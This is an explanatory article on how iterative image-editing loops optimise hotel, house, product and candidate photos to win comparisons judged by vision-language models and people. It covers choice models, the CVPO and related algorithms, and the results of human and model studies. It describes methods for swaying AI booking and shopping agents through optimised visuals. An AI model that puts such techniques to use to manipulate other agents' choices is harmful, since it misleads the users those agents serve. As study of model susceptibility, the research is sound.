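# Editing images to win comparisons: how generated images are optimised against the people and models that choose between them

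## How choices between images are modelled

Image editors built on generative AI can rework a photograph repeatedly. If a person or an AI model compares each new version with the best one so far, and the editor continues from the winner, the judges can end up choosing the edited picture more often than the original. Sellers, hotels and job applicants all have reasons to want such a picture, and developers of image generators use the same kind of comparison to train and rank their models. Psychologists and mathematicians have worked since the 1920s on what it means to win a comparison.

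A booking agent, meaning software that chooses on a traveller's behalf, might have to pick between two photos of the same hotel room. The hotel supplied the first, and an image editor produced the second from it, given an instruction to make the room more appealing to travellers. The bed, walls and window are in the same places, but the light is warmer and there is a plant in the corner. *Visual Persuasion* (Cherep, M R and colleagues, 2026) gives AI models nearly the same choice. One of its prompts asks for the version of a hotel that would interest more people in booking it. Because the room is the same in both photos, if the agent picks the edited one seven times in ten, whichever photo comes first, then the editing produced the difference.

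"Choice model" can mean either a formula that gives the probability of each pick or a trained system, such as the booking agent, that makes or predicts the pick. The two meanings often appear in the same paper because researchers fit the formula to the choices of such systems, and engineers build it into the training of some of them.

### The systems that choose, score and edit

The booking agent in the example runs on a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and answers in text. One part of the VLM converts each image into a series of numbers. A language model processes these numbers together with the words of the question and generates an answer piece by piece, usually with some randomness. A VLM can therefore pick the edited room on one run and the original on the next. Researchers call a VLM a judge when its job is to pick or score images.

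A reward model takes an image, usually along with the text prompt used to generate it, and returns a single number. It is trained on pairs of images in which people marked the one they preferred, and training adjusts the model until the preferred images tend to get higher numbers. Developers can then use the number in place of a person's judgment, for instance to guide the training of an image generator.

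An instruction-following image editor takes a picture and a written instruction and returns a new picture. Cherep and colleagues, who used Google's Nano Banana model, define the editor as a function of these two inputs. Searching for a better picture therefore means searching for a better instruction. Such an editor regenerates the whole picture, so a request for warmer light can also change the furniture unless the instruction rules that out and the editor follows it.

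People and models already make decisions by comparing images. In *Seeing Like a Shopper* (Kim, Baek and Lee, 2026), VLMs planned shopping trips and selected products from images of supermarket shelves. Their baskets matched the categories in a household's real later trips about as often as one of that household's own past trips did (0.291 against 0.288). Cherep and colleagues also tested hiring, using portraits of synthetic job candidates. Public leaderboards rank image generators by visitors' votes between two outputs, and developers train generators using reward models that learn from similar votes.

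### From a gap in utility to a probability

A formula for choice has to allow for inconsistency, because choosers are inconsistent. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, cite an experiment in which 11 of 12 people failed to repeat their choice when the same set of options came round again. The usual approach gives every option a number, its utility, and lets the difference between two utilities fix how likely each option is to win. In the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, the probability that image a beats image b is

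P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Ua − Ub)))

where Ua and Ub are the two utilities. If they are equal, the exponential is 1 and the probability is one half. If the edited hotel photo leads by 0.85, then exp(−0.85) is about 0.43, and 1/1.43 is about 70%. The original wins the other 30%. Each further step in utility buys less: a gap of 1.5 gives 82%, and it takes a gap of 3 to reach 95%.

The formula uses only the difference between the two utilities. Adding ten to both doesn't change the result, so the scale has no fixed zero and no level that counts as good. An image can have the highest utility in a set where every image is bad.

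Bradley's *Paired Comparisons* (1982) gives the original form of the model, in which each option has a positive "worth" and its probability of winning is its worth divided by the sum of both options' worths. Utility is the logarithm of worth, so a lead of 0.85 in utility means that the edited photo has 2.34 times the worth of the original and that its odds of winning are 2.34 to 1. Bradley credits the mathematician Ernst Zermelo with the same model in 1929, for chess tournaments. The psychologist Louis Thurstone had proposed a similar model in 1927, using a normal curve instead of Bradley and Terry's logistic one. Bradley reports that the two models give very similar results in practice.

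Nobody observes a utility directly, so it has to be estimated from wins and losses. Bradley gives the example of a taste test with 372 comparisons between four variants of a product. The calculation starts with a worth of 0.25 for every variant. It then divides each variant's wins by a quantity that depends on the current worths and on how often that variant was compared with each of the others, rescales the results to add up to 1, and repeats. After about ten rounds the worths settle at 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. The tasters never compared the third variant with the fourth, but they compared both with the first two, so the model can still predict that the third would beat the fourth about 62% of the time, which is 0.229 / (0.229 + 0.143). The model fits the comparisons the tasters did make closely. For example, the second variant beat the first 112 times in 140, and the model expects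 about 116.

Reward models commonly use the same formula in reverse, to infer utilities from choices. The network assigns each image a utility, and the formula converts the difference between the two utilities into a probability for the choice the person made. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the preferred image's utility is 0.85 higher, the penalty is 0.36. If it is 0.85 lower, the penalty is 1.21, and training raises the preferred image's utility relative to the other's.

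### More than two images

A page of search results shows more than two pictures. For larger sets, R. Duncan Luce's 1959 rule gives the probability of choosing an option as its worth divided by the total worth of everything on offer. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model. With more, the probability depends heavily on the size of the set. If the edited hotel photo, with its lead of 0.85, appears on a page with nine rivals that all have the utility of the original, its share is 2.34 / (2.34 + 9), or about 21%, where an unedited photo would get 10%. The same edited photo would win 70% of paired comparisons with the original.

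Economists mostly use Luce's rule in the form known as conditional logit, the subject of McFadden's *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972). In this model, an option's utility is a weighted sum of measurable attributes. For a hotel listing, these might be the price, the guest rating and the brightness of the photo, and the analyst estimates the weights from recorded choices. One way to derive the formula is to suppose that each option's utility receives a random disturbance on each occasion and that the chooser takes the option with the highest total. If the disturbances are independent and follow an extreme value distribution, the difference between two of them follows a logistic distribution, as Rodríguez notes in teaching material on the model. For a choice between two options, this gives the Bradley–Terry formula.

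The weighted sum is useful for images because it can separate the effect of the picture from that of its surroundings. Kim and colleagues fitted a conditional logit to VLMs' choices from labelled shelf images, with separate terms for the product, its letter label and its position. For the most affected model, the letter A multiplied the odds of a product being chosen by 8.8. The label alone therefore added about 2.2 units of utility, well over twice the lead of the edited hotel photo.

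Leaderboards usually report the same quantity on another scale. An Elo rating, which chess players will know, is a score computed from wins and losses, and an entrant with a lead of d points has a win probability of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The Elo formula is the Bradley–Terry formula with base 10 instead of base e and with rescaled units, so one unit of utility is about 174 Elo points.

| Utility gap | Elo gap | Chance that the higher-rated image wins |
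|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 69 | 60% |
| 0.85 | 148 | 70% |
| 1.5 | 261 | 82% |
| 3 | 521 | 95% |

### Where the formulas fail

Luce's rule implies that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever else is on offer. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Luce derived the rule from it, and Gul and colleagues prove that, given enough variety in the options, only Luce's rule satisfies their version of it.

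Luce's rule makes wrong predictions when some of the options are near-duplicates. The standard counterexample, which goes back to the economist Gérard Debreu in 1960, has a traveller choosing between a train and buses that differ only in colour. The same problem can arise with thumbnails. A booking site shows a seaside hotel and a city hotel, and a traveller picks each half the time. The seaside hotel then adds a second listing for the same room, with an almost identical photo. Either seaside photo still splits evenly with the city photo in a pair, so all three have equal utility and Luce's rule gives each a third. The seaside hotel's predicted share of bookings therefore rises from a half to two thirds. But a traveller who recognises the two photos as one hotel will still choose the city hotel half the time and each seaside photo a quarter of the time.

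The error can be large. Gul and colleagues describe a chooser who prefers each of three buses to the train 60% of the time, but takes the train 40% of the time when all four are available. Luce's rule, fitted to the pairwise choices, would predict 18% for the train. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, had already called the independence property "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" and proposed a model that allows the utilities of similar options to be correlated. In Gul and colleagues' model, the chooser first selects an attribute, such as "bus", and then an option that has it.

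They add that what counts as a duplicate depends on the chooser's behaviour and cannot be determined from the objects alone. Two thumbnails that a person would treat as the same picture may be quite different options for a VLM, and only the VLM's choices can show whether they are. It also means that a win rate from pairs is weak evidence of how an image will perform on a crowded page, particularly if the page holds several versions of one photo.

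Cycles are a worse problem because no set of utilities can represent them. Suppose a chooser compares room photos on light, space and tidiness, and picks whichever is better on at least two of the three. Photo A is best on light, second on tidiness and last on space. Photo B is best on space, second on light and last on tidiness. Photo C is best on tidiness, second on space and last on light. A then beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and no three utilities can be ordered that way. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison would rate the photos equally and predict 50% for every pair. An editor that started from C, moved to B and then to A would win both comparisons but end with a photo that loses to C.

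People do sometimes choose in cycles, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) showed that these cycles are consistent and predictable under particular experimental conditions, so they cannot all be treated as noise. Choices that don't form a cycle can still violate strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. According to the review *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (2006), this requirement is logically equivalent to independence of irrelevant alternatives. Over long experience with food and consumer tests, Bradley found that his model usually fits well. When it did not, he often found that one or more items had a characteristic the others lacked, which may have influenced the comparisons that included them.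 A photo with people in it might well have this effect among photos of empty rooms.

Even when a single set of utilities fits, it describes a particular chooser. In a small example in Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper, two tasters compared roast pork from pigs on three different diets. The first taster preferred the first diet in 1 of 10 comparisons, and the second preferred it in 7 of 10. Pooling their results makes the three diets look roughly equally good, which matches neither taster's preferences. Averages over several AI judges, or over people and AI judges together, can hide similar disagreements.

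Utilities also depend on the question asked. A photo can win when the question is which room to book and lose when it is which photo shows the room more faithfully, so Cherep and colleagues include the task instructions in their notation for utility. The measured effect of an edit also depends on the competing image. While Cherep and colleagues are optimising a picture, their judges compare versions of the same room. The later evaluation excludes such pairs and compares images of different hotels, so differences between the hotels contribute to the utility gap as well as the editing. Under Bradley–Terry, this shrinks the measured effect. If an edit raises a photo's utility by 0.85, the edited photo beats the original 70% of the time. Against one hotel photo 2 units above the original and another 2 units below it, the edited photo wins 59% of the time on average, while the original would win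 50%.

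## How the editing loop works

The hotel photo with warmer light and a plant came from a zero-shot edit, a single edit in which the editor follows a general instruction, such as "make this room more appealing", and gets no feedback on the result. An editing loop makes further edits, building on the ones that win. Cherep and colleagues call their version visual prompt optimisation, because the loop improves the written prompt that the editor follows.

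### Searching over instructions

Call the original photo x₀ and an instruction p. The editor turns them into an edited image, x(p). The aim is to

maximise U(x(p)) over all instructions p, subject to I(x(p), x₀) = 1

Here U is the utility that the judge's choices imply for the task, such as booking a hotel. I is an identity test that equals 1 if the two images show the same thing and 0 if they don't. Without this constraint, the loop could win by replacing a shabby chair with a handsome one, and its wins wouldn't measure the effect of presentation.

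The loop searches over written instructions, but it could in principle search over pixels, as research on adversarial examples does. That research changes an image by amounts that people barely notice until a model's answer changes. Written instructions produce changes that anyone can see, so researchers can show the same pairs of images to people. A language model can also write the next instruction, and the instructions leave a readable record of what the loop tried. However, the search can only reach images that the editor can produce from a description.

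Cherep and colleagues divide the instruction into a fixed part and a part that the loop rewrites. For hotels, the fixed part asks for a space that appeals more to travellers and includes the sentence "Keep the hotel space structure itself exactly unchanged." They rely mainly on that sentence to enforce the identity constraint. A loop could also check every edit, for instance by using a VLM to reject images that show a different room, but they found that their editor generally followed the instruction. A later section covers how they tested this.

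The prompts also determine how much an image can change and still count as showing the same hotel or candidate. In the hotel task, they allow changes to ambience, decor, amenities, staging and the people in the picture. In the hiring task, they allow changes to a candidate's clothing, accessories and appearance. A stricter approach is to limit the operations available to the editor. *RetouchLLM* (Moon, Miles and colleagues, 2025) describes a photo-retouching system in which a language model writes short programs using seven operations: exposure, contrast, saturation, temperature, highlights, shadows and texture. These operations cannot add objects to a photo, such as a swimming pool.

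### One round of the loop

The loop finds better edits by trial and error, because a VLM that researchers access over the internet returns only text. If the judge were a formula with known weights, the loop could calculate which change would raise the utility fastest. Instead, a language model proposes an instruction, the editor applies it, and the judge compares the new image with the current best one, the incumbent. If the new image wins, it becomes the incumbent. Otherwise, the incumbent stays and the next proposal draws on what went wrong.

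The judge's comments guide the next proposal. After choosing, the judge has to describe the strengths and weaknesses of the image it rejected and explain what would have led it to choose that image instead. A comment that the room looks cold and empty, for example, suggests what to try next, which a vote alone doesn't. The comment may not give the real reason for the choice, since VLMs can give plausible explanations that have little to do with how they reached an answer. This matters less if the loop compares the resulting images, because an image based on a bad suggestion will tend to lose.

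Eventually the proposals stop helping. A loop can stop after a set number of failures in a row, which Cherep and colleagues call a patience rule. It can also stop when new images win about as often as they lose, which means the Bradley–Terry utility gap between the incumbent and its challengers is close to zero. This shows only that the incumbent is hard to beat with the kinds of edit the language model tends to propose, and a completely different scene might still beat it easily.

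In the formula above, each image is a single edit of the original. The published algorithms also give the editor the latest image or the best one so far, so changes can accumulate. For example, a plant added in round two may still be there in round ten, along with all the later changes.

### Three algorithms

Cherep and colleagues compare three versions of the loop and have released code that runs all of them. Each version can run for 10 to 30 rounds, with Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the judge model throughout.

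VisualTextGrad adapts TextGrad, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues published in 2025 as a method for improving text. Engineers normally train a neural network using a gradient, which gives the direction to change each of the network's numbers to reduce its error. TextGrad replaces the gradient with written criticism. In each round of VisualTextGrad, the editor applies the current instruction, and a critic model then writes feedback on that instruction. The algorithm uses this feedback, along with feedback from the last few rounds, to revise the instruction, and removes anything that would break the identity constraint.

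VisualTextGrad never compares the new image with the old one. It returns the image from round 30, even if the image from round 12 was better. In the published pseudocode, the critic receives only the instructions and the item's category, not the edited image. With only that input, a critic couldn't detect that the editor had failed to make a requested change or had made the image worse.

VisualFeedbackDescent adds the comparison. It takes the original photo as the first incumbent, and each round goes as follows:

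1. A language model writes a new instruction, using the incumbent's instruction and the feedback on failed challengers.
2. The editor produces a challenger.
3. The judge compares the challenger and the incumbent twice, with the display order reversed the second time.
4. If both comparisons pick the same image, that image wins. If they disagree, the judge tries again, up to three times in all.

When a challenger wins, it becomes the incumbent, and the algorithm clears the feedback history because the old comments were about beating a different image. If all three attempts end in disagreement, the pseudocode appears to count the challenger as having failed. The algorithm stops after a set number of consecutive failures.

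Cherep and colleagues devised Competitive Visual Prompt Optimization (CVPO), which keeps two rival images. Both start as edits made using only the fixed instruction. In each round, three judges vote on the pair, with checks for consistency. The winner stays, and a language model uses the judges' feedback and the history so far to write several new instructions for the loser. The resulting images compete with each other to replace the loser. The algorithm stops when the vote between the two rivals is close to a tie.

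The three judges are all Gemini 3 Flash, with different prompts. For hotels, one prompt has the model act as a travel agent choosing for a client. In another, it picks the version that would interest more people in booking, and in the third, the image most likely to lead to a booking. Their votes are less informative than votes from three different models would be, because any bias peculiar to Gemini 3 Flash affects all of them.

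| Algorithm | What a new image has to beat | When the loop stops | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualTextGrad | Nothing | After 30 rounds | 30 |
| VisualFeedbackDescent | The incumbent, in both display orders | After repeated failures in a row | 24.9 |
| CVPO | The other challengers, then the standing rival | When the vote is nearly tied | 17.4 |

CVPO uses the fewest rounds, but with three challengers per round, its 17.4 rounds come to about 52 edits, roughly twice as many as VisualFeedbackDescent makes. An advantage for CVPO could therefore come from having more attempts, so Cherep and colleagues also included a version with one challenger per round when comparing the methods.

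Trying several edits at once makes it more likely that one will work. Moon and colleagues gave GPT-5 a small test in which it had to identify how the brightness of a photo differed from a target. A single guess was right 24.3% of the time. With two guesses, at least one was right 71.3% of the time. If the guesses had been independent, that figure would have been only about 43%, so the second guess must usually have covered a different possibility from the first. To get similar variety, the CVPO prompts call for "VERY diverse" proposals and tell the language model to avoid small, superficial adjustments.

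### One chair, several rounds

The paper's main illustration follows a wooden chair with pale cushions, first shown against a plain white background. The fixed instruction is to make the product more appealing to shoppers without changing the product itself.

Judging by the feedback, an early edit put the chair in a room with white curtains and a light rug. The comments included a complaint that the cushions blended into the background, a request for more contrast in texture on the walls or floor, and a suggestion to use an outdoor setting with greenery and a pool. Only the complaint clearly concerns how well a shopper can see the chair.

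One editing prompt in the example responds to all three comments. It puts the chair on a Mediterranean cliffside terrace in golden evening light, with a turquoise infinity pool behind it and terracotta pots of bougainvillea and olive trees around it. The light is supposed to bring out the wood grain against the deep blue water. Another prompt describes a terrace of hand-painted tiles overlooking the Amalfi Coast at sunset.

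The final image resembles the Amalfi version. A VLM's description of it mentions a tiled patio, a potted olive tree, a side table with refreshments, and a view over a coastal town to the sea. It doesn't mention a pool, although the loop had adopted the judge's suggestion of one in an earlier round. Later rounds don't necessarily keep changes made in earlier ones.

### Other loops that use written feedback

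VisualFeedbackDescent is also adapted from a text method, Feedback Descent (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025). Both text methods belong to research on prompt optimisation, in which one language model repeatedly rewrites another's instructions in response to criticism. Cherep and colleagues used these methods to improve an image-editing instruction instead, and scored the instruction by the comparisons that the edited image won.

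Other researchers use similar loops to make editors follow instructions. *EditThinker* (Zheng, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trained a VLM that scores how well an edited image follows the user's request and how good it looks, then rewrites the instruction. The editor then applies the new instruction to the source image, so mistakes from one round don't carry over to the next. The loop stops when the combined score reaches 8, or after five rounds.

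A loop like this can stop once the editor has done what the user asked. When the goal is to win comparisons, no utility counts as good enough, so the loop has to stop on evidence that its edits no longer help.

*EditThinker* also offers some evidence that written feedback can work. On one benchmark, its loop scored higher than generating many edits and picking the best, with fewer calls to the editor. But revision often fails. To build the training data, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4.1 guide the revision of 140,000 edits and kept only the cases in which some later version scored at least as well as the first, which was about half of them. Some of the rest may have been edits that GPT-4.1 accepted at once, with no later version to score. Even so, there is a considerable risk in keeping each revision without checking it, as VisualTextGrad does.

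### False improvements

A comparison protects the loop from bad edits only if the judge is reliable, and a vision-language model's choice can depend on chance or on the order of the images. Showing the model each pair in both orders deals well with the order effect but much less well with random answers.

Suppose the challenger is exactly as good as the incumbent, and the judge picks at random. In VisualFeedbackDescent, each attempt consists of two comparisons. Both go to the challenger a quarter of the time, both go to the incumbent a quarter of the time, and in the remaining half they disagree and the judge tries again. With three attempts, the chance that the challenger wins is

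1/4 + (1/2 × 1/4) + (1/2 × 1/2 × 1/4) = 7/16

or about 44%. A single comparison would have accepted it 50% of the time, so all the extra work has achieved very little. Much of the blame lies with the retries. If the loop had rejected the challenger after one disagreement, the figure would have been 25%.

If the judge always picks whichever image comes first, the two comparisons always disagree and the challenger never wins. The check has worked as intended, but this judge would also reject every real improvement. If the images are equally good and the judge picks the first one 80% of the time, it would accept the challenger in about 34% of cases.

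Better images are still more likely to win. If the judge picks a better challenger 70% of the time in each comparison, and the comparisons are independent, the challenger wins overall 78% of the time. A worse challenger that the judge picks 30% of the time still wins 14% of the time. Most accepted edits will be improvements while large improvements remain. As those run out, a growing share of accepted edits will leave the image no better or make it worse.

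This makes the loop's history misleading. With a random judge, ten equal challengers would produce four or five "improvements" on average, and the record would look like steady progress. Random wins also keep the loop going. If the loop stopped only after five failures in a row, it would need 38 rounds on average to stop with a random judge, which is more than the 30-round limit allows. A long run is therefore weak evidence that there was much to improve.

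CVPO has a related problem because three votes are too few to identify a tie. If each judge independently picked one rival 70% of the time, the panel would split two to one, in either direction, in 63% of rounds. The ten-round minimum prevents such a split from ending the search at the start.

Moon and colleagues avoid accepting edits at random by replacing the judge with a formula that measures how closely a photo's brightness, contrast and similar qualities match those of reference photos. The current photo is always among the candidates, and the formula always gives the same photo the same score, so the score can never get worse from one round to the next. They stop after at most ten rounds because they saw little improvement beyond that. But a photo can move closer to the references by this measure without looking better to anyone.

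A loop that keeps its VLM judge can require more evidence before accepting a new image, but it will then reject more real improvements. If a challenger had to win in both orders three times in a row, a random judge would accept an equal image less than 2% of the time, but a challenger with a 70% chance of winning each comparison would succeed only 12% of the time. The loop can also pool evidence across rounds. *Automatic Prompt Engineering for Scalable Prompt Inversion in Text-to-Image Ad Generation* (2026) presents a system for advertising images that collects a language model's choices between pairs and passes them to a dueling-bandit optimiser. Such optimisers search for the best option using noisy comparisons, typically by updating an estimate of each option's quality after every result.

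Whatever selection rule the loop uses, it chooses the final image partly because that image won earlier comparisons, so those wins overstate how good it is. Cherep and colleagues therefore measure the effect with new comparisons after the loop has finished.

### Loops with human panels

Sellers can run the same kind of loop with people as the judges. PickFu's *Amazon main image optimization* is a set of instructions from a consumer-survey company for improving a product's main picture on Amazon, the one that shoppers see in search results. PickFu designed the procedure so that an AI agent can run it with little human help:

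1. Fifty respondents rank the current image against those of two or three competitors.
2. The agent reads their comments and lists specific visual changes to try.
3. An image generator produces two or three variations, each with one or two of the changes.
4. Fifteen respondents choose between a variation and the original. This repeats until a variation scores at least 70, and the agent gives up if five or more iterations produce no winner.
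5. A fresh panel of 50 ranks the winning variation against the same competitors as before.

The question throughout is "When shopping on Amazon, which product would you buy?"

This loop is more cautious than those of Cherep and colleagues in two respects. Each variation is compared with the original image, so doubtful wins can't accumulate. PickFu also advises testing one major change at a time, so that the seller knows what made the difference. When the chair was moved to a Mediterranean setting, the light, floor, plants and view all changed, and any of them could have produced a win.

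Fifteen people are still a small panel. If the score is the percentage of votes, a variation needs 11 of the 15 votes to reach 70. An image no better than the original has an even chance with each respondent, so it passes about 6% of the time. Five iterations with two variations each make ten attempts, and if none of the ten images is better or worse than the original, the chance that at least one passes is about 46%. An image that 70% of shoppers prefer passes only about half the time.

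In the fourth step, the first variation to reach 70 ends the search, so no later survey in that step can correct a lucky score. PickFu defends its small panels by saying that the next survey corrects any noise in the last one, but here only the final panel can do that. Its members had no part in selecting the image. If a variation is no better than the original and reached 70 by luck with its 15 respondents, it has no better chance in the final test than the original would have.

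The final test can show an improvement that is only chance, because it compares two separate surveys. If three products had equally popular images, their order in each survey would be random, and an unchanged image would rank higher in the second survey about a third of the time. If it came last in the first survey, which is when a seller is most likely to want a new picture, it would rank higher two thirds of the time. PickFu's prompt for AI agents treats any rise in rank as a real improvement, but its instructions for people say that a rise of only one place means the image did not beat the category.

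A sharper test would show 50 new respondents the winning variation and the original side by side. An image no better than the original would win at least 70% of those votes only about once in 300 tries. This test wouldn't measure how the image does against competitors, so a careful seller would want both surveys.

PickFu warns that its surveys indicate the direction of a change in clicks but don't guarantee its size. To measure the size, sellers can test on actual shoppers. Amazon's *Optimize product content and increase sales with A/B testing* describes trials that compare an alternative version of a listing with the existing one. Amazon automatically publishes the alternative if it performed significantly better, unless the seller turns this option off. Amazon also encourages sellers to keep testing, but the more trials they run, the more likely it is that an image no better than the current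 one will win by luck.

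## How far editing shifts the choices of models and people

Cherep and colleagues ran all three loops on 400 pictures, 100 for each of four tasks: buying a product, buying a house, hiring a candidate and booking a hotel. The product photos covered 20 categories, the houses were all close to the average price in their dataset, and the job candidates were synthetic people. Before optimising the pictures, the researchers used their image editor to enlarge each one and make it square, so the originals also carry some of the editor's traces. This makes a judge less likely to favour the edited versions for those traces alone.

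After the loops finished, nine VLMs were shown pairs of images and asked which hotel, house, product or candidate they would recommend. Every model saw every pair in both orders, and the main results leave out a pair if the model's answer changed with the order. One of the nine, Gemini 3 Flash, had been the judge inside the loops. The other eight were held-out judges, which played no part in the optimisation, so their choices show whether an image optimised against one model also wins with others.

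### What the models chose

For each loop, the researchers compared originals, zero-shot edits and optimised images, which are the final images the loop produced. A version's score is its average chance of winning against the other two. The two chances in each of the three pairings add up to 1, and each score averages two pairings, so the three scores add up to about 1.5. If editing made no difference, all three would be 0.5. Zero-shot edits would also score 0.5 if they beat every original and lost to every optimised image, so a score near 0.5 can still mean a large improvement over the originals.

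Across the nine models and three loops, originals scored between 0.22 and 0.34, zero-shot edits between 0.50 and 0.61, and optimised images between 0.65 and 0.76. With CVPO's images, scores rose most for Qwen-3-VL, from 0.22 for originals to 0.73 for optimised images, and least for GPT-5.2, from 0.33 to 0.67.

One short editing instruction produced about two thirds of the gain in utility, and an average of 17 rounds of searching produced the rest. These shares come from a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the nine models' average scores for CVPO, which puts zero-shot edits about 0.8 above the originals and optimised images about 1.2 above them. At those values, a zero-shot edit would beat an original in 69% of direct comparisons. An optimised image would beat an original in 77% and a zero-shot edit in 60%.

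These percentages are rough, partly because leaving out inconsistent answers exaggerates a preference. If a model has a 70% chance of picking the edited image in each order, and its two answers are independent, they will agree for 58% of pairs, and 84% of those will favour the edited image. Comparing images of different hotels or products makes the preference look smaller.

The optimised images also did well with the eight held-out models. Images edited with CVPO scored 0.46 more than the originals when Gemini 3 Flash was choosing, and 0.42 more on average when the held-out models were. The gain was larger with Qwen-3-VL and GPT-4o than with Gemini 3 Flash. A seller who optimises a photo against one model can therefore expect it to do better with others, at least among models of this generation.

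### What people chose

The human studies involved 154 people. In the first, 64 people each made 30 choices between originals, zero-shot edits and optimised images. The table shows their scores next to the average for the nine models.

| Loop | Chooser | Original | Zero-shot edit | Optimised image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualTextGrad | Models | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| VisualTextGrad | People | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
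| VisualFeedbackDescent | Models | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| VisualFeedbackDescent | People | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| CVPO | Models | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| CVPO | People | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

People chose the optimised images far more often than the originals, whichever optimisation loop had made them. In direct comparisons between the two, they picked the optimised image about 83% of the time for job candidates, 76% for houses, 72% for hotels and 66% for products. The models' scores exclude inconsistent answers, which widens their gap between optimised and original images, while the human scores include every answer, so people may be about as easy to sway with these edits as the models are.

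The loops' effect on people beyond that of a single edit is less clear. VisualFeedbackDescent raised the human score by a further 0.13, which is statistically significant, but most of the gain came from images of houses, where the score rose from 0.46 to 0.75. CVPO added 0.075, which falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). VisualTextGrad, which never compares its new image with the old one, added nothing.

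The loops raised scores more with the models than with people, and most with Gemini 3 Flash, the model that had judged the edits. VisualFeedbackDescent added 0.24 to the score from Gemini 3 Flash, an average of 0.19 with the other eight models and 0.13 with people. For CVPO, the gains were 0.19, 0.14 and 0.075. This pattern would be expected if the later rounds partly fit the images to preferences specific to Gemini 3 Flash. However, the margin of error on CVPO's human figure is about 0.08 either way, so its gain with people might be as large as its gain with the other eight models.

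### The contest between loops

Cherep and colleagues also compared the three loops' final images, and the results differed between models and people. The models chose CVPO's images 54% to 77% of the time, VisualFeedbackDescent's 56% to 68% and VisualTextGrad's only 13% to 31%. CVPO came first with seven of the nine models. Claude Haiku 4.5 preferred VisualFeedbackDescent's images, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost evenly split between CVPO's and VisualFeedbackDescent's. The version of CVPO with one challenger per round also beat VisualFeedbackDescent, but by a smaller margin, so extra attempts explain only part of CVPO's lead.

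Fifty people made 32 comparisons each in the same contest. They chose CVPO's images 52% of the time, VisualTextGrad's 51% and VisualFeedbackDescent's 48%, and none of the differences was statistically significant. VisualTextGrad lost heavily with every model, but people chose its images most often for hotels and products.

People may slightly prefer CVPO's images to VisualTextGrad's, but they clearly do not share the models' large preference. For the models, the difference between the two loops averaged 51 percentage points. In the human study, differences between loops within a single task had standard errors of about 5 points for hotels, so a gap close to that size would have been obvious. Cherep and colleagues warn that their human studies cannot detect small differences in this contest. The features that separate the loops' images may therefore matter only to models, or they may affect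 people too weakly for the study to detect.

The models preferred the other loops' images to VisualTextGrad's more strongly than their own earlier choices would predict. Against originals and zero-shot edits, VisualTextGrad's images scored 0.67 with the models, close to CVPO's 0.70. Under Bradley–Terry, those scores imply that VisualTextGrad's images should win about 44% of the time against the other loops' images, but they won only 19%. No single set of utilities fits both results. The models may prefer almost any elaborate edit to a plain original, but reliably pick the more elaborate image when both are elaborate.

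Other research has found that models respond to some visual cues more readily than people do. *Do Vision-Language Models Understand Visual Persuasiveness?* (Park and Kim, 2025) used 562 pairs of an image and a message for which four human raters agreed on whether the image was persuasive. The VLMs called too many of the images persuasive. A person in the picture raised the odds that a model would call it persuasive by 56% to 148%, depending on the model, but made little difference to the human ratings. The loops often added people to hotel pictures, and this may be one of the changes that work better on models than on people, although judging whether a picture supports a message is a different task from choosing a hotel.

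### The edits that recur

To find out what the loops had changed, Cherep and colleagues had a VLM describe the differences between each original and its optimised version. They converted the descriptions into lists of numbers that place similar descriptions close together, then grouped them into progressively larger clusters. A language model summarised each cluster in at most 50 words, working from the summaries of the smaller clusters inside it. The top summary for each task and loop covers all 100 images. CVPO's summaries include these edits:

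| Task | Recurring edits |
|---|---|
| Hotels | Indoor trees, flowers and walls of living plants; velvet, marble and gold; amber lighting; murals; well-dressed guests and staff |
| Houses | Sunset or dusk skies with artificial light; lawns and flower beds; patios, pools and fire pits; removal of power lines, signs and vehicles |
| Job candidates | Business suits and glasses; offices and city skylines; closer cropping; smiles and eye contact; tablets and portfolios |
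| Products | Furnished rooms and gardens; plants, textiles and laptops; golden light; people using the product; open products with their contents on view |

The other loops made much the same changes. Cherep and colleagues take this as a sign that the edits reflect stable preferences in the models, and perhaps in people. The evidence for that is fairly weak, because the loops are not independent. All three use the same image editor and judge model, and most of the recurring hotel edits are kinds the prompts already suggest.

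A list of common edits also can't show which ones win comparisons. A dusk sky might help sell a house, or the editor might just tend to add one whenever it adds garden lights. As a partial test, Cherep and colleagues turned CVPO's summaries into a single instruction for each task and applied it in one edit, without further feedback. They call the results distilled edits.

For hotels and houses, models chose the distilled edits more often than ordinary zero-shot edits, which closed part of the gap to the optimised images. For job candidates, the distilled edits did slightly better than the optimised images. On 20 new pictures per task, edits made with the same instructions beat the zero-shot edits in three of the four tasks. This makes the technique much less work to use, because someone can run the loop on a hundred pictures, write down what worked, and improve other pictures with one edit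 each.

Products were the exception. The distilled instruction did worse there than simply asking for a more appealing picture, probably because it combined advice from very different products. Opening a wallet to show cash and credit cards may make it look good, but that advice doesn't help with a bed. When Cherep and colleagues wrote separate instructions for each category, new pictures edited this way scored 59%, against 56% for zero-shot edits and 36% for originals. They regard this as strong support for their explanation. The separate instructions did remove the disadvantage, but their lead over zero-shot edits could be chance (p ≈ 0.1).

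The distilled instructions also tell the editor to act as an expert and to avoid "small superficial adjustments". The zero-shot instruction doesn't, so some of the advantage could come from asking for bolder changes of any kind. A fairer comparison would add both directions to the zero-shot instruction without the list.

### Newer models

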